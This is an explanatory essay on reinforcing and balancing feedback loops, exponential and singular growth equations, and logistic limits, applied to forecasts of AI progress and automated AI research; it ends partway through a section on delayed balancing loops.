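# Exponential growth, stable equilibrium and feedback loops in forecasts of AI progress

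## Reinforcing loops, balancing loops and what they do over time

Forecasts of AI progress often start from a quantity that has doubled at regular intervals for years. One such quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power developers need to train an AI system to a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. On average, efficiency doubled about every nine months over that period.

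A steady run of doublings isn't enough to show whether growth will continue, because several quite different processes can produce one, and some of them are close to slowing down while the run still looks perfect. So the forecaster has to ask what has been producing the doublings. In *Why Systems Surprise Us*, a chapter of her textbook *Thinking in Systems*, Donella Meadows treats the graph of a system's history as a clue to the stocks, flows and feedback loops that make up its structure, and she uses that structure to explain the graph.

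### Stocks, flows and the sign of a loop

A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the water in a bath, the money in an account or the population of a country. A flow is the rate at which a stock grows or shrinks, such as litres per minute, pounds of interest per year or births per year. People easily confuse the two. Half closing the tap cuts the flow, but the bath keeps filling. Likewise, a technology that improves less this year than last year has still improved.

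A feedback loop exists when a stock influences its own flows. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to further change in the same direction, as when a larger population has more babies and so grows larger still. In a balancing loop, a change leads to a push in the opposite direction, as when a warm room causes the thermostat to cut the heating. Engineers call these positive and negative feedback, without implying that the first is good or the second bad. Cunningham and colleagues remark that most technologies arguably have feedback loops, so finding one around AI is not in itself remarkable.

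The sign of a loop depends on how many of its links reverse the direction of a change. A link does this if an increase in the cause leaves the effect lower than it would otherwise have been. A loop with an even number of these links (including zero) is reinforcing, and a loop with an odd number is balancing. The University of Leeds' *Longer Feedback Loops* describes a loop of four quantities in which a rise in A raises B, which raises C, which lowers D, and the fall in D raises A. The links from C to D and from D to A both reverse the change. The two reversals cancel, so the original rise in A leads to a further rise, and the loop is reinforcing.

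George Richardson's *Loop Polarity, Loop Dominance, and the Concept of Dominant Polarity* defines a loop as positive if a slight increase in the stock raises the net flow into it, and negative if the increase lowers that flow. If x is the stock and dx/dt its rate of change, the sign of the loop is the sign of the slope of dx/dt plotted against x. When the influence passes through several intermediate quantities, the chain rule makes the overall slope the product of the slopes of the links, so the loop is negative exactly when an odd number of those slopes are negative.

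The count goes wrong if a single link has the wrong sign, and some links have no single sign. The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams* gives the effect of price on revenue as an example. A higher price brings in more money per unit but usually reduces the number of units sold. Anyone who draws one arrow from price to revenue has to guess which effect is larger, so it is better to draw two paths, each with its own sign.

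### A savings account and a heated room

If £1,000 is left in an account that pays 7% interest a year, it earns £70 in the first year and £74.90 in the second, because the first £70 also earns interest. This is a reinforcing loop, since a larger balance earns more interest and that interest increases the balance further. After ten years the account holds £1,967, after twenty £3,870 and after thirty £7,612.

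This is exponential growth, growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. Its most convenient measure is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. At 7% a year, the doubling time is the number of years t for which 1.07^t = 2, which is ln 2 ÷ ln 1.07, or 10.2 years. (Dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives nearly the same answer for low rates.) The doubling time doesn't depend on the starting amount, so balances of £1,000 and £1 million both take 10.2 years to double, and another 10.2 years to double again.

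On an ordinary graph, the account's balance makes a curve that steepens until the early decades look flat. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances upward stand for equal multiplications, so the step from £1,000 to £2,000 is as tall as the step from £4,000 to £8,000. The account always takes the same time to double, so its balance forms a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The line bends upward if the percentage rate rises and downward if it falls, though the yearly gain in pounds may still be larger than ever when the rate is falling. Forecasters plot trends in technology on logarithmic scales because these show changes in the growth rate that the eye would miss on an ordinary graph.

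Suppose a room is at 10 degrees, the thermostat is set to 20, and the heating closes 20% of the remaining gap each hour. In the first hour the gap is 10 degrees, so the room warms by 2, to 12. In the second hour the gap is 8, so the room warms by 1.6, to 13.6. Over the next three hours it reaches 14.9, 15.9 and 16.7 degrees. After ten hours the room is at 18.9 and warming by about a fifth of a degree an hour.

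A warmer room means a smaller gap between the target temperature and the actual one, so this link reverses the direction of change. A larger gap means more heating, and more heating means a warmer room, so the other two links preserve it. One reversal makes the loop balancing. Richardson writes such a loop as dx/dt = (x* − x)/T, where x* is the goal and T is the adjustment time, which sets how quickly the gap closes. The slope of dx/dt against x is −1/T, which is negative for any positive T.

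The gap in the room shrinks by a constant percentage in each period, just as the savings grow by a constant percentage. The gap halves about every three hours, and on a logarithmic scale it would also form a straight line, sloping downward.

### Stable and unstable equilibrium

A stock is in equilibrium when its inflows and outflows are equal, so its level stays constant. The flows need not stop, since a bath with the tap running and the plug out holds its level if water drains as fast as it enters. Stocks in equilibrium can respond very differently to a disturbance, which can be tested by changing the level slightly.

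A heated room has settled at 20 degrees when someone opens a window and lets it cool to 19. After the window is closed, the gap of 1 degree shrinks to 0.8 after an hour, 0.64 after two, and so on towards zero. Because the room returns to 20 degrees, that temperature is a stable equilibrium.

If the owner of the savings account withdraws £700 at the end of every year, a balance of £10,000 stays constant, because it earns £700 in interest. If the balance is £100 higher, the interest rises to £707 and the account gains £7 after the withdrawal. That gain also earns interest, so the excess over £10,000 grows by 7% a year. If the balance is £100 lower, the interest no longer covers the withdrawal, the shortfall grows at the same 7%, and the account is empty in 68 years. The £10,000 balance is an unstable equilibrium, because the reinforcing loop amplifies a small change in either direction.

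Nobody could distinguish this account from one with a stable equilibrium by looking at past balances, because both would show a flat line. A long period without change is therefore poor evidence that a quantity will return to its old level after a disturbance. Stability depends on the sign of the slope of net flow against stock at that level, which Richardson also uses to define the sign of a loop. The equilibrium is stable if a rise in the stock reduces the net flow into it, and unstable if a rise increases that flow.

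The vocabulary comes from control engineering, the design of machines that return to a set position after a disturbance. Jay Forrester learned control engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under the founder of its Servomechanism Laboratory. During the Second World War, he went to the Pacific for the laboratory to repair a hydraulically controlled radar system on an aircraft carrier, according to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*. In the mid-1950s he founded system dynamics, which Lane and Sterman (2011) describe in *Jay Wright Forrester* as joining feedback control theory to digital computing to simulate social systems. Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, calls Forrester's 1961 book *Industrial Dynamics* the founding work of the field.

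### What a diagram of signs leaves out

System dynamicists often sketch a system as a causal-loop diagram, which names the quantities, links them with arrows and gives each arrow a sign. The diagram shows which way each loop pushes, but not how hard, how fast or for how long. The labels need to be right before anyone estimates strength, speed or duration, and they are often wrong.

Many causal loop diagrams mark an arrow "s" if the effect moves in the same direction as the cause and "o" if it moves in the opposite direction. *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited* (Richardson, 1997) returns to a flaw in this notation that Richardson had described in a 1986 paper. His example is an epidemic in which, for simplicity, nobody recovers. The infection rate is a flow into the stock of sick people, so the number of sick people grows as long as the rate is above zero. An "s" on the arrow from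 the rate to the number wrongly implies that the number falls when the rate falls. Every complete loop contains a stock, so every loop has at least one arrow on which the letters are wrong. Richardson recommends plus and minus signs, which can be read as "adds to" and "subtracts from", preferably with boxes around the stocks. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 1986 paper when they separate stocks from flows in their own diagrams of AI research, so that each diagram corresponds to one set of equations.

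A correctly labelled causal-loop diagram still doesn't show how large each effect is. In *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics*, Schaffernicht considers what happens to a population when its birth rate drops. Suppose a country has 20,000 births and 10,000 deaths a year, and births fall to 15,000. The population keeps growing, but by 5,000 a year instead of 10,000. With 18,000 deaths a year, the same fall in births would turn growth into decline. The diagram has the same arrows and signs in both cases. Schaffernicht concludes that only experienced modellers should use causal-loop diagrams and that teachers should replace them with small models that students can run. That seems too harsh, since the diagrams show at a glance which loops exist, but he is right about forecasting, which needs numbers.

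Elasticity is the usual measure of how strongly one quantity affects another. It is the percentage change in the effect when the cause changes by 1% and everything else is held fixed. If a laboratory employs 1% more researchers and makes 0.5% more improvements a year as a result, the elasticity of improvements with respect to researchers is 0.5. If the elasticity stays at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises yearly improvements by about 41% (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41). On a graph of effect against cause with logarithmic scales on both axes, the elasticity is the slope of the line.

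Elasticities multiply around a loop, just as signs do. In the central loop of the model by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. No link reverses the direction of a change, so the loop is reinforcing. If the first link had an elasticity of 0.8 and the second an elasticity of 0.5, 1% better algorithms would lead to only 0.4% more improvements per year. Whether the loop by itself could keep growth from fading depends on this product of the elasticities, not on the loop's sign.

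A reinforcing loop that is too weak may not produce lasting growth. Richardson's example is the consumption multiplier in economics. Government spending becomes people's income, and they spend part of it, which becomes income again. The loop is reinforcing by the count of reversals. Yet if people spend 80% of each extra pound, a permanent rise of £100 million in yearly government spending adds £100 million to yearly income, then £80 million, then £64 million, and so on, until yearly income settles £500 million higher. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby took this kind of convergence as a sign that the concept of feedback was inadequate for complex systems. Richardson answers that the multiplier also contains a balancing loop, because average income adjusts towards current income, and that this loop dominates whenever people spend less than they receive.

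The diagram also doesn't show speed. An account that pays 7% a month has the same diagram as one that pays 7% a year, but its balance doubles in ten months instead of ten years.

The epidemic best shows why it is hard to predict how long a loop will keep its current strength. If each sick person in a town of 1,000 infects one in a thousand of the remaining healthy people every week, 10 sick people cause about 10 new cases in a week, and the number of sick nearly doubles. With 500 sick, there are 250 new cases, a rise of 50%. With 900 sick, there are only 90, a rise of 10%, because few healthy people are left to infect. The signs in the diagram stay the same throughout. A forecaster with the early counts and a correct diagram would know that the spread must eventually slow as healthy people run out, but could not predict the week without knowing the size of the town and the rate of infection.

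## How the strength and speed of a reinforcing loop set the kind of growth

A savings account grows exponentially because the bank pays the same percentage on every balance. A technology that helps to improve itself may instead grow by a smaller or larger percentage each year, because further advances may become harder or easier to find as it improves. Both cases are reinforcing loops, but their growth paths differ greatly after a few doublings.

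### One equation with several outcomes

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the equation that economists and AI researchers usually choose for such a loop:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is its gain per year, and k sets the starting pace. The growth exponent p is an elasticity, which means that if A is 1% higher, the yearly gain is p% higher. By Richardson's definition, the loop is reinforcing for any p above zero, because a higher A brings a larger gain. Growth is exponential only when p is exactly 1.

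If dA/dt = kA^p and A starts at 1, dividing both sides by A^p and integrating gives A = (1 + (1 − p)kt)^(1/(1 − p)) for any p other than 1, and A = e^(kt) for p = 1. With k = 0.1, A initially grows at 10% a year for any p.

| Years | A at p = 0.5 | A at p = 1 | A at p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
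| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 40 | 9 | 54.6 | – |

The percentage growth rate is kA^(p − 1). If p is 0.5, the rate falls from 10% to 5% as A grows from 1 to 4, although the gain per year doubles. If p is 1.5, the rate rises from 10% to 20% over the same range. Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate keeps rising.

When p is 1.5, growth is also singular, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date. The first doubling takes 5.9 years, the next 4.1 and the next 2.9. Each takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take exactly 20 years in total. For any exponent p, each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the previous one. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation must stop fitting before that date, but it may fit well over a very large range of A until it does.

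The doublings keep the same length only at p = 1, which is why economists call exponential growth a knife-edge in this equation. At p = 0.9 each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, so the eleventh takes twice as long as the first. At p = 1.1 the eleventh takes half as long as the first. With any exponent above 1, the quantity reaches infinity in a finite time, which gets later as the exponent falls towards 1. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, finds that with k set to 1, the quantity reaches infinity at time n when the exponent is (n + 1)/n. That is time 1 for an exponent of 2, time 10 for 1.1 and time 100 for 1.01.

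A long run of evenly spaced doublings therefore needs an explanation. Sometimes p is 1 for a structural reason, as in a young bacterial colony, where each cell divides at the same pace however many others there are. Technologies have no comparable reason for p to be 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress there takes an ever larger research effort.

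This growing effort can itself produce exponential growth. Suppose p is 0.5, but the yearly gain also rises in proportion to the number of researchers, which grows by 5% a year. The growth rate of A is then 0.1 × L/√A, where L is the number of researchers relative to the start. While A grows by 10% a year, √A grows by 5%, the same as L, so the growth rate stays at 10%. A therefore matches the p = 1 column of the table every year.

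Growth at 10% is a stable equilibrium in this example. If a lucky discovery doubled A overnight, the growth rate would fall to 7% and then climb back. But if the number of researchers stopped growing, the rate would begin to fall at once. Ord credits this explanation to the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 traced the exponential rise of technology to an exponential rise in population. A straight line on a logarithmic scale can thus come from a loop with p near 1, or from a weaker loop and a growing supply of people, money or computing power. If the supply stopped growing, growth would slow in the second case but could continue at about the same rate in the first.

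### A loop that amplifies a single push

Engineers also measure a loop's strength by its gain g, the fraction of a change that comes back after one trip round the loop. A single push of size 1 returns as g, then g², then g³, so its total effect is S = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …. Multiplying S by g gives the same sum without its first term, so gS = S − 1, and therefore S = 1/(1 − g), provided that g is below 1.

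A gain (g) of 0.5 doubles the initial push, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, after which the effect stops growing. Richardson's consumption multiplier works the same way. People spend 80% of each extra pound, so g = 0.8 and income settled at five times the initial push. Higher gains also take longer to play out. With a gain of 0.5, four rounds deliver more than nine-tenths of the total, while with a gain of 0.9 this takes 22 rounds. The total becomes very sensitive to the gain near 1. Raising the gain from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from ten to twenty times the initial push.

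A microphone in front of its own loudspeaker forms a reinforcing loop. If a singer holds a note and each trip around the loop returns the sound at half its strength, the loop has a gain of 0.5. The returning sound adds a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the note settles at twice its original strength. With a gain of 0.9, it settles at ten times its original strength. With a gain of 1.1, each trip returns more sound than went in, and the note grows into a howl that gets louder until the amplifier reaches its limit.

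Crossing the threshold at g = 1 has a different effect from crossing the one at p = 1. A loudspeaker returns the same fraction of a loud sound as of a soft one, so the change per trip is always proportional to the level. In the growth equation, that means p = 1 at every gain, with k equal to g − 1 per trip. Raising the gain past 1 turns k from negative to positive, so a sound that used to die away grows exponentially, but never super-exponentially, however high the gain. Raising p past 1 turns a falling growth rate into a rising one.

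Sound also dies away by itself, so each trip round the microphone loop has to renew all of it, and the sound fades if the loop returns only part. But an improvement in a technology remains in use, and later improvements add to it. A microphone loop with a gain of 0.5 therefore levels off at twice the first push, whereas a technology with a growth exponent of 0.5 reaches 4 after 20 years and 9 after 40, and keeps rising without limit.

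### How several loops combine

Most technologies have several loops acting on them. The elasticities within each loop are multiplied together, and the results for all the loops are then added, because a 1% rise in A affects the yearly gain through every loop at the same time.

In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms lead to further improvements by two routes. One runs through the capability of AI systems, and with the elasticities used earlier its strength is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The other runs directly from the stock of known algorithms to the next discovery. Known methods can suggest new ones, but finding them also uses up the easy discoveries. If the direct route has an elasticity of 0.5, the total is 0.9 and the growth rate falls over time. If AI systems then become more useful to researchers, so that the elasticity of improvements with respect to capability rises from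 0.5 to 0.7, the strength of the capability route rises to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and the total to 1.06. Growth then speeds up even if the number of people and the amount of computing power stay fixed, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

Ord derives p for the case in which AI systems do all the research. He starts from Jones's equation, dA/dt = δL^λ × A^(1 − β), where L is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way, and β is above 0 if ideas become harder to find. When AI systems supply the labour and computing power is fixed, doubling their efficiency, A, doubles the labour. L is then proportional to A, so p = 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the A^(1 − β) term contributes 0.6 and the labour term another 0.6, so p is 1.2.

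Studies of AI research often report a different number, the return to research r, which is how many times the technology doubles when research effort doubles. In Jones's equation, r = λ/β, or 1.5 with the same figures. (Ord uses r for the growth exponent instead.) The return r and the exponent p both rise above 1 once λ exceeds β, but their values usually differ. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect fully automated AI research to fade if r is below 1, hold its rate if r equals 1, and accelerate for as long as r stays above 1.

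Cunningham and colleagues write r as the direct effect of research effort divided by 1 minus the elasticity of the direct route, so here r = 0.6/(1 − 0.6). The formula contains the same 1/(1 − g) factor as the microphone example. Existing knowledge amplifies the effect of research effort, and the larger loop keeps accelerating only if the amplified effect is strong enough.

Any of these elasticities can change, so a total that is above 1 this year may not be above 1 next year. Suppose training an AI system involves two steps of 50 hours each, and AI can speed up only one of them. At first, a 1% improvement in that step makes the whole process about 0.5% more efficient. After a tenfold improvement, the step takes 5 of the remaining 55 hours, and a further 1% improvement makes the whole process only about 0.09% more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect imbalances of this kind to produce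 growth spurts, which end when the part that AI can't improve takes up most of the time.

Adding up the strengths of the loops also fails when several stocks build up together. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study networks in which several fields of research feed one another and higher economic output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues explain that one can test for this by building a matrix of how strongly each stock affects the yearly gain in every other, then checking whether its dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which each further pass through the network eventually multiplies a change.

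Suppose algorithms and computer chips each have their own loop of strength 0.5. Suppose also that 1% better chips raise the yearly gain in algorithms by 0.8%, and 1% better algorithms raise the yearly gain in chips by 0.45%. The dominant eigenvalue is then 1.1, which is above 1, so algorithms and chips accelerate together. Adding the strength of the loop through both (0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36) to the 0.5 from the algorithms' own loop gives only 0.86, because this leaves out the chips' own loop, which amplifies every change that passes through chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* applies similar reasoning to loops through software, chip technology and chip production, and concludes that AI progress is more likely to accelerate with all three than with any one of them.

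### Acceleration without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A reaches infinity at a finite date whenever the exponent p is above 1. Ord shows this is a peculiarity of the formula. He replaces kA^p with any positive function f(A) and works out how long A takes to grow.

When A grows at f(A) per year, it needs 1/f(A) years for each further unit of height. Adding these times over the whole climb gives the date of the infinity:

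t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If the integral is finite, growth is singular. When f(A) = 0.1A^1.5 and A starts at 1, the integral equals 20, which is the date in the table. When f(A) = 0.1A, the integral is infinite, because each doubling takes the same 6.9 years and A must double infinitely many times.

Ord's example of a case in between is dA/dt = A log A. The percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential. But it rises too slowly to make the integral finite, so A is finite on every date. With a factor of 0.1 in front and a start at A = 10, log A grows by 10% a year and doubles about every seven years. A reaches 100 after seven years, 10,000 after 14, 100 million after 21 and 10^16 after 28. Successive doublings of A take less time, but the times shrink only about as fast as the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, a series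 with no finite sum.

Ord finds this form plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A, because colleagues help one another a little. Moravec found the same behaviour in 2003 and also noticed that squaring the logarithmic factor makes growth reach infinity in a finite time again. Only a narrow range of functions lies between exponential growth and this singular growth. Ord would consider that range a minor detail if feedback were instantaneous.

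### Growth in rounds

Each round of a feedback loop takes time. When a microphone is thirty metres from its loudspeaker, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to cross the gap. People often don't notice steps that short, and a continuous equation describes them well enough. In AI research, one round can take months or years, because somebody has to design, train and deploy the next system before it can help with its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

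If A gains f(A) once per round, its next level is A + f(A). If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the first five rounds bring it to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², A would have reached infinity by the end of the first round. When A grows in rounds, it becomes enormous but is finite on every date, because only finitely many rounds have ended and each has added a finite amount. The same holds for any f, as long as the rounds can't become shorter than some fixed minimum.

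Singular growth therefore needs rounds whose length shrinks towards zero. Under Ord's theorem, A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times (T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on) have a finite sum and the gains in each round (ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on) have an infinite sum. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. If the gains add up to a finite amount, even infinitely many rounds leave A below a ceiling. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period and raise A past every level.

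Exceeding one condition can't make up for missing the other, as Ord shows with two extreme loops. In the first, generation times shrink as 1/n and each round multiplies A by 2^A. The times sum to infinity, so there is no singularity despite the huge gains. In the second, generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth round adds only 1/n. This loop does have a singularity, because its times have a finite sum and its gains sum to infinity.

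In this extreme pair, the singular loop is nevertheless much slower at first. Starting from 1, the loop without a singularity reaches a number with 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over two units of time. The singular loop has added only about 69 after 50 units of time, when it is halfway to its singularity. Ord accepts that his classes depend on what happens at infinity, and he hopes that they remain useful in a finite world. The term "singular" describes how a model ends, and the comparison suggests that it is a poor guide to how fast anything moves in the next ten years.

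Forecasters usually report doubling times, which depend on both how long a round takes and how much A grows in it. A loop that doubles A every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. If each round squares A and takes the same time, the doubling time falls towards zero, but there is no singularity. A falling doubling time is therefore evidence of acceleration, but it doesn't show that the rounds are getting shorter.

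### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

The idea that faster computers could shorten their own development is more than forty years old. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that the rate of decline was proportional to the size of the computer science community. Once artificial researchers matched the human community in size, doubling the total, the cost would halve every two years.

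He let c be the size of the whole community, measured so that the human community is 1, and arrived at the equation dc/dt = 0.087(c² − 1) + R. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, and R = 1 means that one year's spending would buy, at starting prices, as much capacity as the human community has. When c is large, the squared term dominates, so the growth exponent is 2 and c becomes infinite at a finite date. That takes about 4.5 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because the loop soon contributes far more than the spending does.

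Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down as the date approached, not as something that would really happen. He thought the equations depended above all on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially. He still thought a growth factor of at least 100 within the eleven years was very likely.

In Ord's simpler version of the idea, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that half a year. The generation times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 4, while the speed doubles every time, so both conditions of the theorem hold and the speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4. The model already looks implausible before then, because after ten doublings all the remaining ones must happen in less than a day and a half.

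Some part of the work will refuse to shrink that far. Chan and colleagues name training runs as the most significant candidate in AI, since a run can currently take three months or more. Developers might get round this by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far such methods can go. Even a short minimum changes Ord's schedule completely, as the speed of computers relative to the start shows:

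| End of year | No minimum | Rounds of at least three months | Rounds of at least one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | – | 512 | 16 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 | 32 |

If rounds have a minimum length, growth accelerates until they reach it and is exponential from then on. At three months per round, the speed rises sixteenfold every year, compared with a doubling every two years at the start. The speed never becomes infinite, but it would still grow faster than any society is used to. Ord makes a similar point about danger: if AI sped up research by a constant factor of ten, with no acceleration after that, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

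Ord thinks a minimum generation time is quite likely, and he expects the faster exponential to level off too. The loops in AI research run at very different speeds. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, while better methods for the main stage of training take months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips may take decades. The fastest loop is a poor basis for a forecast because it changes only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and Ord expects it to run out of improvements quickly if the slower loops don't improve anything.

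### What measurements over a finite period can't settle

Ord warns in the conclusion of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth unless the forecaster makes strong assumptions about the formula behind it. The integral test and the theorem about rounds both depend on the whole future course of A. Faster growth later can make up for slow growth now, and a loop that is accelerating today can weaken well before growth approaches infinity.

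Suppose some measure of AI capability, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month. A then grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but finite on every date. A forecaster who considered only the equation dA/dt = kA^p would conclude that p is above 1 and wrongly predict that A becomes infinite by a particular date.

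Measuring the elasticity directly doesn't settle whether growth is singular. For dA/dt = A log A, the elasticity is 1 + 1/log A, which is 1.43 when A is 10 and 1.07 when A is a million. It always stays above 1, yet A never becomes infinite in finite time. Ord would count a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for singular growth and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. Near the borderline, small differences in the elasticity determine whether growth is singular, and measurements of AI capability are rough. They also depend on the choice of scale, since growth can be super-exponential on one measure and not on another.

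Exponential growth so far does not rule out faster growth later. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If only people add to knowledge, and do so at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially. In the version he considers most realistic, computers also add to knowledge in proportion to their speed, so their speed becomes infinite at a finite date.

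If people alone would double computer speed every two years, computers in Moravec's model are less than 1% faster than they would be without feedback fourteen years before their speed becomes infinite. They are 14% faster six years before that point and twice as fast two years before it. For most of its history, the curve would pass any ordinary check for exponential growth, even though the feedback loop that eventually drives speed to infinity is present throughout.

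Moravec thought the assumption behind this model was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Growth became exponential when he let speed rise only in proportion to knowledge, but it again reached infinity in a finite time when he let speed rise with the square of knowledge. He had no measurements to show which assumption was right.

For this reason, Ord wants forecasters to look beyond the growth curve and study how the elasticity has been changing, and how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. These are easier to report than elasticities, which have to be estimated using a model and years of data, because a company already knows when its training runs began and ended.

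## How limits and delays turn growth into a plateau, an overshoot or a collapse

Solomonoff and Ord both expected singular equations to become inaccurate well before their values reached infinity. In many growing systems, a growth equation stops fitting because of a balancing loop that was present from the start but had little effect while the quantity was small.

### How the balancing loop takes over

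The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed the standard model of limited growth in the 1830s. His logistic equation describes a population x with limited resources:

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K)

Here k is the growth rate the population would have with unlimited room, and K is the ceiling, which ecologists call the carrying capacity. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives kx − kx²/K. The term kx is a reinforcing loop, the same one as in the savings account. The term −kx²/K is a balancing loop, because a larger population leaves less food for each member. The balancing loop cancels 1% of the growth when the population is at 1% of the ceiling, half of it at half the ceiling, and all of it at the ceiling.

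The epidemic in the town of 1,000 followed this equation in weekly steps. For a slower case, suppose a population starts at 10 and has a ceiling of 1,000, and k is 10% a year. The logistic solution in *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics* (Ruan, 2006) then becomes x = 1,000/(1 + 99e^(−0.1t)).

| Year | Population | Growth rate per year | Gain per year | Population without a ceiling |
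|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.9% | 1 | 10 |
| 24 | 100 | 9% | 9 | 110 |
| 46 | 500 | 5% | 25 | 990 |
| 68 | 900 | 1% | 9 | 8,910 |
| 92 | 990 | 0.1% | 1 | 98,010 |

When the population reaches a tenth of the ceiling, it has grown tenfold and has room for just over three more doublings, but its growth rate is still 90% of k. Twenty-two years later, the rate has fallen to half of k.

Richardson says dominance shifts from one loop to the other where the slope of dx/dt against x changes sign. For the logistic equation, the slope is k(1 − 2x/K), which is positive when x is below 500 and negative above it. The yearly gain therefore peaks at 500, the inflection point of the S-curve. The percentage growth rate falls from the start, so the curve bends on a logarithmic graph long before the yearly gain starts to shrink.

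The inflection point comes at half the ceiling only because the percentage growth rate in this equation falls linearly as x rises. Under Richardson's more general rule, dominance shifts at the level where a 1% rise in x cuts the percentage growth rate by 1% of its value. If the rate is k(1 − (x/K)²), which stays high for longer, the shift comes at 58% of the ceiling. If the rate falls in proportion to the logarithm of x, reaching zero at K, the shift comes at 37%. Doubling the level at the inflection point therefore gives the ceiling only if the curve is logistic.

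### Equilibria and thresholds

The logistic equation has two equilibria, because dx/dt is zero when x is 0 and when x is K. The slope of dx/dt against x shows which is stable. At 0 the slope is k, so a few animals that reach an empty island multiply. At K it is −k, so a small gap between the population and the ceiling shrinks by about 10% a year in the example. A population of 990 gains about one member a year, while a population of 1,010 loses about one.

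The slope test covers only small disturbances, but in the logistic equation every population above zero ends at K. Its history affects only how long this takes. If a hard winter kills half the animals, for example, the population reaches K some years later.

Other populations need a minimum size to survive. Ruan describes species whose members hunt in packs, or insects that overcome a host's defences by gathering in large numbers. Reproduction falls when such a species becomes too sparse, which biologists call the Allee effect. A simple equation with a threshold T is

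dx/dt = kx(x/T − 1)(1 − x/K)

With k at 10% a year, T at 100 and K at 1,000, there are equilibria at 0, 100 and 1,000. The slope is −0.1 at 0 and −0.9 at 1,000, so extinction and the ceiling are stable. The slope at 100 is +0.09, so the threshold is unstable. A population of 90 shrinks by 0.9% a year at first and eventually dies out, while one of 110 grows by 0.9% a year at first and levels off at 1,000.

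A temporary disturbance can have a permanent effect here. If a hard winter reduces the population from 150 to 90, it dies out even if every later winter is mild. Likewise, bringing in 20 animals once could save a population of 90.

Above the threshold, the growth rate rises from zero to 20% a year at a population of 550, then falls back to zero at the ceiling. Growth is super-exponential while the rate is rising, even though the ceiling is fixed.

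### When the balancing loop responds late

In the logistic equation, the population responds to crowding at once. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson pointed out in 1948 that real populations often respond late. According to Arino, Wang and Wolkowicz (2006), this was a short remark in a much longer paper on circular causal systems in ecology. In the water flea *Daphnia*, the number of young depends on how much food there was when the eggs formed. By the time they hatch, other water fleas may have filled the remaining space. Hutchinson therefore made the balancing loop respond to the population as it was some time τ earlier:

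dx/dt = kx(t)(1 − x(t − τ)/K)

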